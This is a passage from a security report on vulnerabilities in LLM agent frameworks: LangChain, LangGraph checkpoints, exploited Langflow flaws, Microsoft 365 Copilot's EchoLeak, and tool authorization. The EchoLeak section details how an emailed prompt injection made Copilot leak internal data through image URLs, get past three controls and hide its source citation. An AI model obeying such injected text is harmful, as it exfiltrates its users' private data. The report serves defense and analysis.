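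The functions could read only text, JSON and YAML files. Tokarev, who published the flaw for the security company Cyera in March 2026, argues that this restriction offered little protection, because organizations often keep passwords and access tokens in these formats. In Tokarev's hypothetical example, a user of a prompt-sharing platform uploads a prompt that refers to a credentials file on the server, and LangChain inserts the file's contents when someone loads the prompt. The attacker would still need to see the completed prompt or a reply that repeated it, a step the example omits.

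NVD's *CVE-2026-34070 Detail* lists version 1.2.22 of langchain-core as the fix. The functions now reject paths that lead outside the intended folder, although developers can turn the check off for configurations they trust. Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions*, a copy of the official advisory, adds that LangChain will remove these functions in version 2.0.0. It directs developers to the newer saving and loading functions, which were involved in CVE-2025-68664. Moving to the newer functions removes this flaw because they do not open files named in a configuration. But LangChain's documentation now warns against using them to load strangers' prompts.

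## The LangGraph checkpoint flaws disclosed in 2026

In June 2026, Check Point Research described two flaws in LangGraph that together could give an attacker control of a server. One was in the code that searched saved checkpoints, and the other was in the code that loaded them. Yarden Porat, who had also found the reserved-key flaw in langchain-core, reported both. The attack did not go through a language model, so a filter on prompts or replies could not have caught it.

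### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a snapshot of an agent's state after a step. In an example from LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves four checkpoints for a two-step graph: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each step. Each contains the application's data at that point, the name of the next step, and metadata such as the step number. Checkpoints with the same thread ID form a thread, which often corresponds to one conversation. For the refund assistant, a thread would contain the customer's email, the order record and any refund the model had proposed.

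An agent can use checkpoints to resume paused runs and earlier conversations, or to restart from its last successful step after a failure. A developer investigating a strange answer can also use them to replay the run from an earlier point.

LangChain suggests listing the checkpoints of every thread to build a view for administrators or for debugging. A shop might also let customers search their own past conversations. LangGraph's history function accepts a filter of field names and values. For example, a filter could select checkpoints whose "user ID" field is "alice".

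### Field names that became part of the query

LangGraph can store checkpoints in several databases, including SQLite, a small database that runs inside the application. To search the checkpoints in SQLite, LangGraph turned a metadata filter into an SQL query. It passed the filter's values separately, as parameters, but inserted the field names into the query text without checking them, so anyone who could choose a field name could change the query. GitHub's official advisory, *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025), describes this flaw, CVE-2025-67644.

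Unlike the prompt-to-SQL attacks, this is ordinary SQL injection, because LangGraph's own code built the query. Developers usually write field names themselves, which may be why nobody treated them as input. An application was vulnerable if users could supply the name of a field, but not if they could only enter a value for a fixed field.

An attacker could use this flaw alone to bypass the filter and read other people's checkpoints. The maintainers play this down on GitHub, arguing that users who can search by any field probably already have legitimate access to the whole checkpoint database. That is plausible for an internal debugging tool, but much less so for a customer search page, where the filter may be all that separates one customer's conversations from another's. The maintainers accept that the flaw defeats this kind of separation.

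NVD's *CVE-2025-64104 Detail* (October 2025) describes an earlier SQL injection flaw in the same package's store component. Porat also found that LangGraph's SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers inserted numbers, such as the result limit, directly into some queries. The code declared these values as integers, but Python does not enforce such declarations, so text could get through. LangChain changed these queries as a precaution.

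### A loader that called whatever the data named

LangGraph normally saves checkpoints in MessagePack, or msgpack, a binary format more compact than JSON. It covers basic data such as text and numbers, and LangGraph extended it to store Python objects. According to Porat (2026) in *From SQLi to RCE*, the saved data for some of these objects specified a Python module, something in that module to call, and a value to pass to it. To rebuild the object, the loader imported the module and made the call.

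This works well for restoring values such as the exact decimal amount of a refund. But the loader did not restrict which functions the data could name, and Python includes functions that run operating-system commands. This flaw, CVE-2026-28277, let anyone who controlled the saved data run code on the server. Porat had found no similarly direct way to run code through the reserved-key flaw.

LangChain's maintainers considered the loader flaw a secondary problem. GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026) describes it as a "post-exploitation" issue, meaning that an attacker must already have broken in and be able to alter the stored checkpoints, perhaps with stolen database credentials. The flaw would then let the attacker turn write access to the database into control of the application. The maintainers wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no practical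 way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments.

### How the flaws combined

When LangGraph searched for checkpoints, it passed each row of the query's results to the loader. An attacker could use the search flaw to make the query return an extra row that was never stored in the database, containing a fake checkpoint the attacker had written. LangGraph passed this row to the loader too, and the loader ran the code specified in the checkpoint.

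The attacker therefore did not need to alter any stored data. A malicious checkpoint only had to appear in the results of a query, despite the assumption in the loader flaw's advisory that it had to be in the database. Once an outsider can change the query, there is a trust boundary between the database and the loader, and LangGraph had no check there.

The attacker's code ran with the application's rights. According to Check Point, this could expose API keys, all the agent's past conversations, customer records and a route into the company's internal network. An injected instruction in a customer's email might produce one improper refund, and an approval rule might still stop it. Code running on the refund assistant's server could use the shop's payment credentials without involving the model or the approval rule. It could also change how the assistant treated every later customer, which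 makes it more serious than poisoned memory that only misleads an agent.

### Why neither score was critical

The official scores were 7.3 for the search flaw and 6.8 for the loader flaw, both well below "critical". CIRCL's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025) reproduces a slightly higher NIST score of 7.8 for the search flaw, and PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-83* (2026), an entry in a database of Python package flaws, gives the loader flaw 7.2.

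| Flaw | Assessment | Score | Access assumed | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | GitHub | 7.3 | Local access with ordinary privileges | Serious exposure of data, minor tampering |
| Search | NIST, in CIRCL | 7.8 | Local access with ordinary privileges | Serious exposure, tampering and disruption |
| Loader | GitHub | 6.8 | A nearby network, with high privileges | Serious exposure, tampering and disruption |
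| Loader | PyPA | 7.2 | Any network, with high privileges | Serious exposure, tampering and disruption |

Both assessments of the loader flaw assume high privileges because the attacker would have to alter stored checkpoints, a requirement the search flaw removed. GitHub's score for the search flaw reflects exposed data and minor tampering, but not what the loader might do with a fake result. The scores are defensible for each flaw alone, but they understate the danger to an application that had both. A team that rushed only critical fixes would have put off both updates.

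The score of 7.3 assumes local access, which is questionable even for the search flaw alone. Local access usually means that the attacker can already run something on the machine, but the advisory's own example of a vulnerable application accepts field names through a web request.

The combination of flaws has no CVE of its own, and so no official score, but Check Point calls it critical. If an attacker can reach the search page over the internet and gain full control of the application, the CVSS formula gives 9.8 when the page requires no account and 8.8 when it requires an ordinary one. Critical scores start at 9.0, so the label fits only if the page requires no account. According to Check Point, self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, so the developer decides whether to require a login.

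Check Point sums up the problem as "Individual bugs get caught. Chains get missed." The company sells testing that looks for such chains, but this case supports the point. Other researchers discovered each of the two flaws independently of Porat in November and December 2025.

### Which applications were exposed

According to Check Point, an application was exposed only if its developers hosted LangGraph themselves, kept its checkpoints in SQLite or Redis, and let users control the filter passed to the history function.

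The Redis flaw, CVE-2026-27022 (score 6.5), affected a JavaScript package that did not escape the field names or values in a filter. According to GitHub's *RediSearch Query Injection in @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis* (2026), the flaw let attackers read other users' threads, but the advisory describes no way to run code.

LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, was not affected. It stores checkpoints in PostgreSQL and does not let customers configure a different checkpointer, so attackers could not reach the vulnerable search code.

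Check Point puts LangGraph's downloads at about 46.5 million a month but gives no count of vulnerable servers. The download figure is a poor guide to that count because automated builds can download the same package many times, and most applications may never have offered a search with user-chosen fields. LangChain recommends SQLite for experiments and local work and PostgreSQL for production. But its *langgraph.checkpoint.sqlite* also suggests SQLite for "lightweight deployments", so some public applications probably used SQLite.

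The maintainers reported in March 2026 that they had no evidence of attacks using the loader flaw. MITRE's *LangGraph* (2026), the official CVE record, includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that also found no exploitation. Both statements came about three months before Porat published the details of the combined attack, so they don't cover any later attempts on unpatched servers.

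### The fixes

Porat reported all three flaws to LangChain on November 19, 2025. LangChain fixed the search flaw on December 10, the Redis flaw in February 2026, and the loader flaw on March 5.

Published accounts disagree about some of the fixed versions. The official advisories give these:

| Flaw | Package | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 (search in SQLite) | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite | 3.0.1 |
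| CVE-2026-27022 (search in Redis) | @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis | 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-28277 (loader) | langgraph | 1.0.10 |

The Hacker News lists 1.0.1 as the fixed version for Redis, which is one version too early. For the loader, Porat's timeline instead lists version 4.0.1 of langgraph-checkpoint, a separate package that contains the loader and comes with LangGraph, so developers should check the version numbers of both packages. MITRE's record still lists no public patch, but the advisory does.

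The December update alone stopped the combined attack. Field names could no longer change the query, so an outsider could no longer insert a fake checkpoint into its results. The loader was as dangerous as before, but reaching it now required write access to the database, as the maintainers had assumed. Their statement in March that they knew of no practical attack was reasonable for updated applications, but it did not hold for a server that still had the old SQLite package and an open search filter.

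The March fix for the loader added a strict mode, but it is off by default, so upgrading alone does not provide the full protection. In strict mode, the loader rebuilds only a built-in set of safe types, such as dates and decimal numbers, plus any that the developer lists. LangGraph can generate much of this list from the data types the application declares. Without strict mode, the loader logs a warning about an unlisted type but still rebuilds the object.

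LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), released on November 14, still allows any Python type by default, though LangChain recommends strict mode for new applications. According to the warning, a future version will block unlisted types. The developer sog tried to approve a type through an environment variable, then asked how to stop the warning in *How to register type in langgraph* on LangChain's forum. A reply explained that the setting had done nothing because LangGraph has no variable of that name.

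Even strict mode has gaps. Some third-party checkpointers cannot receive LangGraph's list, so LangGraph may skip the restriction and log a warning. Custom loading code can also bypass the restriction. The maintainers therefore advise restricting write access to the checkpoint database as well.

The loader has had other flaws of this kind. In June 2026, days after Porat's report, OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) listed CVE-2026-48775, which affects JSON rather than msgpack checkpoints in langgraph-checkpoint versions up to 4.1.0. Its score is also 6.8. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) again describes a secondary problem that matters only if an unauthorized party can alter the stored data.

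## Langflow: flaws that attackers exploited

Attackers have exploited flaws in Langflow, a visual builder for LLM applications, since April 2025. Its users build applications called flows, which a Langflow server can run for other people. IBM acquired Langflow along with DataStax and now handles reports of its security flaws.

Each component is a piece of Python code, and users can write their own. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on custom components calls this a supported feature and warns that its abuse could expose all the data and secrets available to the server. Running users' code is part of Langflow's purpose, just as running a model's queries was the purpose of LangChain's SQL chain. The server's safety therefore depends on checking who supplied the code and whether they may run it. Many of the flaws disclosed in 2026 let requests bypass these checks.

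### The record of attacks

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws for which CISA has evidence of attacks. It held six Langflow flaws as of October 30, 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). The security company VulnCheck keeps a similar list, and *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, gives the dates from both.

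| Flaw | Score | What went wrong | Listed by VulnCheck | Listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 9.8 | The function that checks component code required no login | April 12, 2025 | May 5, 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 9.4 | A malicious web page could misuse a logged-in user's session | January 23, 2026 | May 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 9.8 | Langflow included code from an untrusted source | February 14, 2026 | July 21, 2026 |
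| CVE-2026-33017 | 9.3 | Anyone could send code to the function that builds public flows | March 19, 2026 | March 25, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 8.4 | A user could get past a permission check by changing an identifier | June 26, 2026 | July 7, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 9.8 | Attackers without an account could run code on default installations | August 4, 2026 | August 4, 2026 |

VulnCheck also lists six exploited Langflow flaws that CISA does not. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on another, CVE-2026-0768, in September. CISA listed CVE-2026-0770 more than five months after VulnCheck did, so a flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

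The best-documented early attacks used CVE-2026-33017. Sysdig, a security company, set up vulnerable decoy servers within hours of the official advisory on March 17. Its *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attempt about 20 hours after the advisory. Nobody had published working attack code, but the advisory explained the flaw well enough for attackers to write their own. About 25 hours after the advisory, one attacker began reading a decoy's environment variables, where Langflow servers typically keep API keys and database passwords. Over 48 hours, attacks came from six internet addresses, but Sysdig thinks four of them probably belonged to one operator.

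Other flaws went unused for longer. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone read files on a Langflow server. The advisory appeared in March 2026 with a working demonstration, but CrowdSec first detected an attempt on August 19. The true delay may have been shorter, because CrowdSec began looking for this attack only on August 3 and VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited on August 11. Even so, the 20-hour figure is better read as an example of how fast attacks can start than as a typical delay.

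Reiter and colleagues observed two attackers on VulnCheck's decoy servers. The first broke in eight days after VulnCheck set up the server, through a flaw that let uploaded files be saved outside their intended folder. Over the following weeks, this attacker installed remote-access software and ran a program that collected credentials and sent them to an outside server. VulnCheck investigated on June 8, nineteen days after the break-in, and added the flaw to its list that day. A flaw's listing date can therefore be later than the first attack.

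The second attacker used CVE-2025-3248 in April 2026, a year after its disclosure. The attacker mined cryptocurrency, turned off the server's audit log, exploited a second Langflow flaw and began scanning for other targets. The Hacker News reported on a similar mining campaign, documented by the security company Trend Micro, in which the malware also shut down rival miners.

VulnCheck counted more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three flaws on its decoys. This is good evidence that the attacks work and that attackers run them on a large scale. The number of victims can't be inferred from this count, because VulnCheck left the decoys vulnerable on purpose and one automated tool can attack the same server many times. VulnCheck also found hundreds of real Langflow servers on the internet that were still vulnerable, but it did not say how many of them attackers had broken into.

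### Public flows and an incomplete list

A developer can publish a flow for visitors to use without an account, so the function that builds public flows accepts requests without a login. CVE-2026-33017 arose because this function also accepted a flow definition from the visitor, including Python code, and ran that code without a sandbox. *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) gives 1.9.0 as the first version without the flaw.

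The same function had another flaw in July. Langflow tried to reject public flows containing components that can execute code by checking them against a list of forbidden components. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026), which reproduces the official record, the list omitted several agent components that could run code. An attacker without an account could again run code on the server, in versions up to 1.10.1. The severity score of 8.1 was lower than the March flaw's, partly because IBM considered the attack harder to carry out.

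Langflow also makes flows available through Agent-to-Agent (A2A), an interface that lets agents call each other. IBM's *Security Bulletin* of August 24 explains that the public A2A route did not run the check, so even a complete list would not have protected it. This flaw, CVE-2026-19286, scored 9.8. Attackers could exploit it only if an operator had turned on A2A and published an agent flow that needed no login. Version 1.11.2 fixed it.

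### The setting that disabled custom components

Some operators want to let people build flows without letting them run their own code. Langflow has an optional setting for this that turns off custom components and permits only trusted ones. To enforce it, Langflow has to detect untrusted code wherever a flow might contain it.

Several earlier flaws had defeated this setting. In CVE-2026-7803, according to IBM's *Security Bulletin*, the validator skipped any component whose type was missing, and Langflow later ran the component's code anyway. After the fix, Langflow blocked components that contained code but no type. In CVE-2026-9201, Langflow identified trusted code by a shortened fingerprint, which IBM describes as a cryptographic weakness. A shorter fingerprint makes it easier to find different code that matches it.

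CVE-2026-19295 let attackers bypass the component check through the type names in a flow template. A template records the type of each input, such as text or a number. When Langflow prepared these inputs, it passed the type name to a library that could evaluate it as Python. Langflow restricted the fields that were supposed to contain code, but an attacker could leave those unchanged and put code in the type name instead. As in the LangGraph search flaw, where a field name became part of an SQL query, developers treated text as a label but another component treated it as code.

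An attacker needed an account that could save and build flows, and could then use the flaw to run operating-system commands with the server's rights. IBM scored it 9.9, assuming the harm could extend to systems beyond Langflow. The flaw mattered most to operators who had turned off custom components. It changed less for those who had left them on, because their users could already supply Python.

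The same August bulletin describes CVE-2026-18729, which scored 8.8. One built-in component that runs Python lacked the check that Langflow applied to similar components. Users could alter this component's code through an internal route with a weaker filter than the usual one. Version 1.11.2 fixed both flaws, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-19298* (2026) describes another way to bypass authorization when building a flow, which remained until version 1.11.3.

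Langflow's restriction on reading local files had the same weakness. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on that setting reports that the chat input and several other components read files without calling the function that enforced the restriction. This broke the principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access. When developers must add the check to each component separately, they can forget it each time they write a new one. Placing the check where Langflow runs code or opens a file would make such omissions less likely.

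Attackers and researchers were both paying much more attention to Langflow in 2026, and most of the disclosed flaws were old ones that affected every version since 1.0.0. The number of disclosures therefore doesn't by itself mean that Langflow became less secure that year.

### An assistant that could write components

Langflow's built-in Agentic Assistant can write components for users. In CVE-2026-110193, someone with a low-privileged account could get it to generate or submit component code containing operating-system commands, which then ran on the server. IBM scored the flaw 8.8. The assistant was a confused deputy because code resulting from a user's request ran with the server's authority.

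IBM's short description does not specify which check failed. Langflow scans component code for dangerous operations, and IBM had reported a flaw in that scanner, CVE-2026-17632, in versions up to 1.10.3. But the assistant flaw affected versions up to 1.12.8, so earlier repairs to the scanner did not prevent it. Instructing the assistant about what to write would not reliably fix the flaw either, for the reasons shown in the prompt-to-SQL experiments. The server has to check what the code can do, whether a person or a model wrote it.

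### Automatic login

Langflow has a setting that logs every visitor in as a superuser, an administrator with full rights, without a password. This is convenient for a developer working alone on a laptop. The setting is described in the code as being for development environments only, but it was still on by default in version 1.12.8.

Langflow can offer its flows as tools to outside applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools. In August, IBM (2026) reported that Langflow could treat MCP callers without an account as superusers. IBM described the flaw as the result of an incomplete fix to an earlier one and said version 1.11.2 repaired it.

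In October, IBM disclosed CVE-2026-93680, a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 that let attackers without an account bypass Langflow's authentication. According to The Hacker News, IBM described one of the four flaws disclosed that day as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". IBM did not say which one, but it was probably CVE-2026-93680, since that is the authentication flaw. If so, the August fix had left a way around the login.

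A public test for the flaw connects to Langflow through MCP without credentials and lists the available tools, but runs no code on the server. Its author tested it on version 1.8.4 with automatic login on. The author lists versions 1.5.0 through 1.11.4 as affected, while IBM lists 1.0.0 through 1.12.8. IBM doesn't say whether turning off automatic login protects an older server, so operators can't rely on doing that instead of updating.

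Another of the four flaws, CVE-2026-110186, let attackers run code without an account and also scored 9.8. Version 1.13.0 fixed all four and turned automatic login off by default. The new default helps operators who never look at the setting and would limit the harm from a future mistake in the automatic-login code. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, found no reports of attacks on the four flaws as of November 3. IBM published records for 29 other Langflow flaws on October 29.

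### What operators need to do

Operators first need to know which versions of Langflow they run and where. This can be hard because a Langflow server often begins as a prototype that the security team doesn't know about. CrowdSec describes such prototypes as having "quietly acquired a public IP", an address that anyone on the internet can reach. Langflow's features for sharing flows also encourage operators to put it online.

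Versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 both came out on October 22, but only 1.13.0 fixed the two critical flaws. An operator who stayed with the 1.12 series and installed its newest release remained vulnerable to both. By contrast, operators who installed the newest release available on August 25, version 1.11.5, had the fix for CVE-2026-19298 ten days before its public record appeared.

Sysdig advises keeping Langflow behind a firewall or a separate login system. This would have stopped strangers from sending requests directly to the vulnerable functions, including those with flaws nobody had yet disclosed. It offers less protection against CVE-2025-34291, in which the harmful requests came from the browsers of legitimate users. CrowdSec noticed that the IP addresses it recorded for that attack belonged to the people the attackers had tricked. A firewall also does little against flaws that anyone with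 an ordinary account can exploit.

Critical updates need to be installed within hours or days. Sysdig puts the median time for organizations to install a patch at about 20 days, while attackers needed 20 hours in March. Official deadlines can be slow too. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) shows that CISA set a deadline of May 26, 2025, for a flaw that VulnCheck had listed as exploited on April 12. Attacks also require less skill than before. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) reports that Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing and carrying out attacks, gained six Langflow modules in October, five of them for critical flaws that let attackers run code.

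IBM offers no workaround for the October flaws, so operators who cannot update immediately should cut off access to the server. Before upgrading to 1.13.0, operators should back up the database, the secret key and uploaded files. Those who relied on automatic login must also prepare their account for password login. Langflow warns against reinstalling to fix login problems after the upgrade, because that can permanently delete flows.

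The file-reading flaw that CrowdSec tracked exposed the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Anyone with that key can forge a token for any account, including an administrator's, and the key keeps working after an update until the operator replaces it. Replacing the key helps only after the update, because an unpatched server would expose the new key too. CrowdSec recorded attempts to exploit the flaw from 275 addresses in August but could not tell whether any succeeded.

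Operators of exposed servers should also replace the API keys, database passwords and cloud credentials stored there, even if the logs show no sign of an attack, because VulnCheck's second attacker turned logging off. Some of these secrets could leak without anyone taking over the server. IBM explains that in CVE-2026-19300, Langflow removed secrets from public flows by looking for common credential names, but missed secrets stored under several other names. After a confirmed break-in, the operator needs to rebuild the server from a clean system before putting new keys on it, because updating Langflow would not remove changes such as the hourly task that the first attacker set up.

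## EchoLeak: several controls defeated in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Microsoft did not build it on LangChain, but like many LangChain applications, it searches for documents, uses a model to read them together with the user's question, and displays the answer in a browser. EchoLeak is a well-documented example of several controls failing in sequence in a product that thousands of businesses used.

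Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider could send an employee an email that later made Copilot send internal data to the outsider's server, without the employee clicking on anything.

### How an outside email reached internal data

When an employee asks Copilot a question, its retriever searches the material that employee can open, including emails, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Anyone can email an employee, so the search also covers text from outside the organization, even though only employees can use Copilot (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

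The attack worked only if the email reached the employee's mailbox and the employee asked Copilot something that made the search retrieve it. The model then followed instructions in the email and put internal data into a web address in its answer. When the browser displayed the answer, it tried to load an image from that address, and the request carried the data out.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, although the employee had to use Copilot. The Decoder attributes the attack to Copilot scanning emails in the background, but in Ravia's account the email took effect only after a search retrieved it. Ravia's team got Copilot to retrieve the email for questions on various topics but gave no success rate.

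The attack could expose anything in the model's input: the conversation so far, retrieved files and messages, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organization. Ravia calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text causes a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot acted as a confused deputy because it used the employee's permission to read internal files to carry out the sender's instructions.

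Researchers disagree about how new the attack was. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first known prompt injection turned into a working way to steal data from a production system. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's post, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Removing the need for a click was an advance, but hiding data in a web address was a familiar method.

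### Three controls in sequence

The first control was a classifier that was supposed to detect outside text resembling a prompt injection and block it before the model read it. Ravia notes that such classifiers are hard to train because real examples are scarce and an injection can take almost any subject, tone or language. Microsoft (2025) describes its classifier as probabilistic, meaning that it can miss attacks, and writes that its overall approach does not depend on blocking every injection. The controls on Copilot's output therefore had to stop any attack the classifier missed.

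Next, a filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answer to keep employees from clicking unsafe addresses, including ones with data hidden in them. But it did not check whose instructions had led the model to write a link. An occasional missed link would have done little harm if the classifier had blocked every injection, but a single one was enough to leak data once the model was following an outsider's instructions.

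The last of the three was a content security policy, which is a web page's set of rules for where the browser may load material from. Copilot's page allowed images only from listed sites, most of them Microsoft's own, which should have stopped the browser from requesting an image from an outsider's server. But the browser checked only the address against the list and did not examine the data in the request, so the policy offered no protection if an answer contained internal data in an address that the list allowed.

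Each control was adequate only if another caught what it missed. When the classifier missed an injection, the output controls had to stop it, but they were safest when no injection had reached the model. None of the three controls checked whether text from an outside sender was determining what happened to internal data. This analysis is inferred from what the controls inspected, since Microsoft has not published its designers' reasoning.

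The browser rule made the attack harder. Reddy and Gujral explain that if only the first two controls had failed, the employee would still have had to click a link for the data to leave.

Copilot also normally names the sources of its answers, which might have alerted an employee that an outside email was involved. But this safeguard depended on the same model that had processed the outsider's instructions, and Ravia's team could prevent Copilot from naming the email. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

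### Severity, fix and reported attacks

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both assessments, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), list the attack as working over a network and requiring neither an account nor any action by the user. As with LangChain's serialization flaw, they differ on whether the harm extended beyond the vulnerable software. Microsoft assumed that it did and also counted minor tampering, while the US database's score reflects only the exposure of data. Microsoft's position on that question is easier to defend because the data came from mailboxes and file stores with their own access rules.

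Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on June 11. Unlike Langflow's operators, customers had nothing to install, but Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack before the fix. Aim Security told reporters that the full fix took five months.

Outsiders cannot inspect the repair the way they can compare two versions of LangGraph. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that remove some links and embedded images from incoming external content, and options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages.

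Microsoft said that no customers were affected. In a statement to Cybersecurity Dive, a spokesperson thanked Aim Labs for reporting the flaw "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". Aim Labs knew of no victims either, and CISA had recorded no exploitation as of June 14, 2025. Microsoft is best placed to know because it runs the service, and nothing public contradicts its statement, but customers have little means of checking it.

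### The recommended defences

Reddy and Gujral mainly recommend keeping outside email separate from internal data, so that the model's input never contains both. They also recommend controls on the model's output and on the browser. Their paper rates eight defences against the steps of an attack like EchoLeak. The table gives the ratings for two of those steps.

| Defence | Stops outside text from drawing on internal data | Stops data from leaving without a click |
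|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text as separate within the prompt | Yes | No |
| Using only internal sources by default | Yes | No |
| Allowing only approved formats in the answer | Yes | No |
| Allowing or blocking web addresses by list | Not applicable | Yes |
| Strict browser rules on images and connections | Not applicable | Yes |
| Loading images only through a controlled intermediary | Not applicable | Yes |
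| Human review of outside content | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring outgoing data | Not applicable | No |

These ratings are theoretical. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, although a comment on the table refers to "our tests". They also contradict themselves about using only internal sources. In the table, they rate this control as unable to stop data from leaving without a click, but in the text they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing. The browser could still load an image, but an outsider's email can't put internal data into the image's address if the model never reads the two together.

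Their proposals for separation differ greatly in strength. One puts labels around outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Microsoft uses a similar technique, called Spotlighting, and classifies it as probabilistic. Like the prompt rules in the SQL experiments, this kind of labeling works only if the model follows the instruction.

A stronger proposal is to group retrieval sources by how far the application trusts them and answer each question from one group only. The application would use internal sources unless the user explicitly asked about something from outside. An employee could still have Copilot summarize a supplier's email, but the model would read it without access to internal files. An instruction hidden in the email might distort the summary, but the model would have no internal files to send. The application would also need to leave out earlier parts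 of the conversation, since they can contain internal data too.

Keeping external and internal data completely apart makes Copilot less useful. An employee may have good reason to ask whether a supplier's offer fits an internal budget, which requires both. A less drastic alternative is to track where each piece of data came from.

### Microsoft's optional separation

In May 2026 Microsoft announced a control that lets administrators keep outside email out of Copilot's input. It is off by default. When it is on, Copilot will not search, summarize or otherwise draw on such email, according to Microsoft's *MC1301714* (2026), a notice to administrators. A preview began in June 2026, but Microsoft has repeatedly postponed the general release. Microsoft (2026) originally listed it for July 2026 in its product roadmap. The notice, updated in November, now gives June 2027, two years after the disclosure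 of EchoLeak.

*DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a test of the control in preview. With the control on, Copilot could not find a message from Google about payments, although the message was still in the inbox. The control also applied to email received before the administrator turned it on, so the same question could get a different answer afterward.

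Copilot identifies outside email by comparing the sender's domain with the organization's own list. This check doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, so making an email look harmless doesn't help an outsider. But it blocks long-standing partners as well as strangers, and it treats related companies as outsiders when they have separate Microsoft 365 accounts. The review suggests applying the control only to likely targets, such as executives, if a complete block would lose too much useful information.

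Microsoft also added another detector to its email security service. It looks for prompt injections and quarantines suspicious messages before they reach a mailbox, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). Microsoft turned it on by default for customers with the more expensive version of the service. Many readers will probably prefer it because it acts earlier, according to the review. This helps when it recognizes an attack, but an email it misses still reaches the mailbox. The optional control would still keep that email away from Copilot.

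### Whether more layers would have been enough

Reddy and Gujral conclude that only layered defences can contain this kind of attack. The case offers some support for this, because an attacker had to get past all three controls to steal data without a click. One more working control would have stopped the attack or made it harder.

But Copilot already had layers of defence, and adding to them did not prevent a similar failure. After EchoLeak, Microsoft told reporters it was introducing further defence-in-depth measures. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) then described another chain of weaknesses in Copilot's enterprise search. One click on a link to a genuine Microsoft site could expose emails, calendar entries and company files. The cleaning of Copilot's output and the browser's rules on images both failed again. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, critical and has fixed it.

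The number of layers is a poor measure of how much protection they give together. Multiplying their failure rates is misleading unless they fail independently, and the attacker here was not relying on chance. Ravia describes researchers who kept looking until they found a way past each obstacle. Adding another detector would give such an attacker one more obstacle of a familiar kind.

Microsoft prefers what it calls deterministic defences, which apply fixed rules, because they can guarantee that a particular attack will fail. That guarantee covers only what the rule checks. The link filter and the browser's list were deterministic, unlike the classifier, and both still failed. Keeping outside email out of the model's input would have removed a condition that EchoLeak needed, regardless of how the email was worded or what the browser allowed.

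Neither that separation nor a detector that scans incoming email for prompt injections would have stopped SearchLeak, because its instructions arrived in the link the employee clicked. Copilot treated them as the employee's own request. Willison identifies three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. An assistant for company files needs access to private data. Separation reduces exposure to an attacker's text only for the sources it covers. Microsoft's optional control covers email, but the company's own account of indirect injection also includes web pages and shared documents. Outgoing requests therefore need a control that still works when an attacker's instructions have reached the model by some other route.

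## What agent frameworks check before a tool runs

After an injected instruction reaches the model, an application can still prevent harm by refusing to run the tool call the model outputs. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined what three agent frameworks check before running a tool. The June 2026 audit covers LangChain together with LangGraph; LlamaIndex, a similar framework; and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

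All three provide capability gating, which lets developers limit which tools an agent has, but none provides per-call authorization by default. In the refund example, they would check that the assistant has a refund tool and that the amount is a number, but not whether the shop owes this customer that amount. Unless the developer adds that check, the assistant can become a confused deputy.

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of specific versions and did not test any live services. The paper treats the gap as a design decision that leaves authorization to application developers, and does not claim a CVE for any of the three.

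### From the model's reply to the tool

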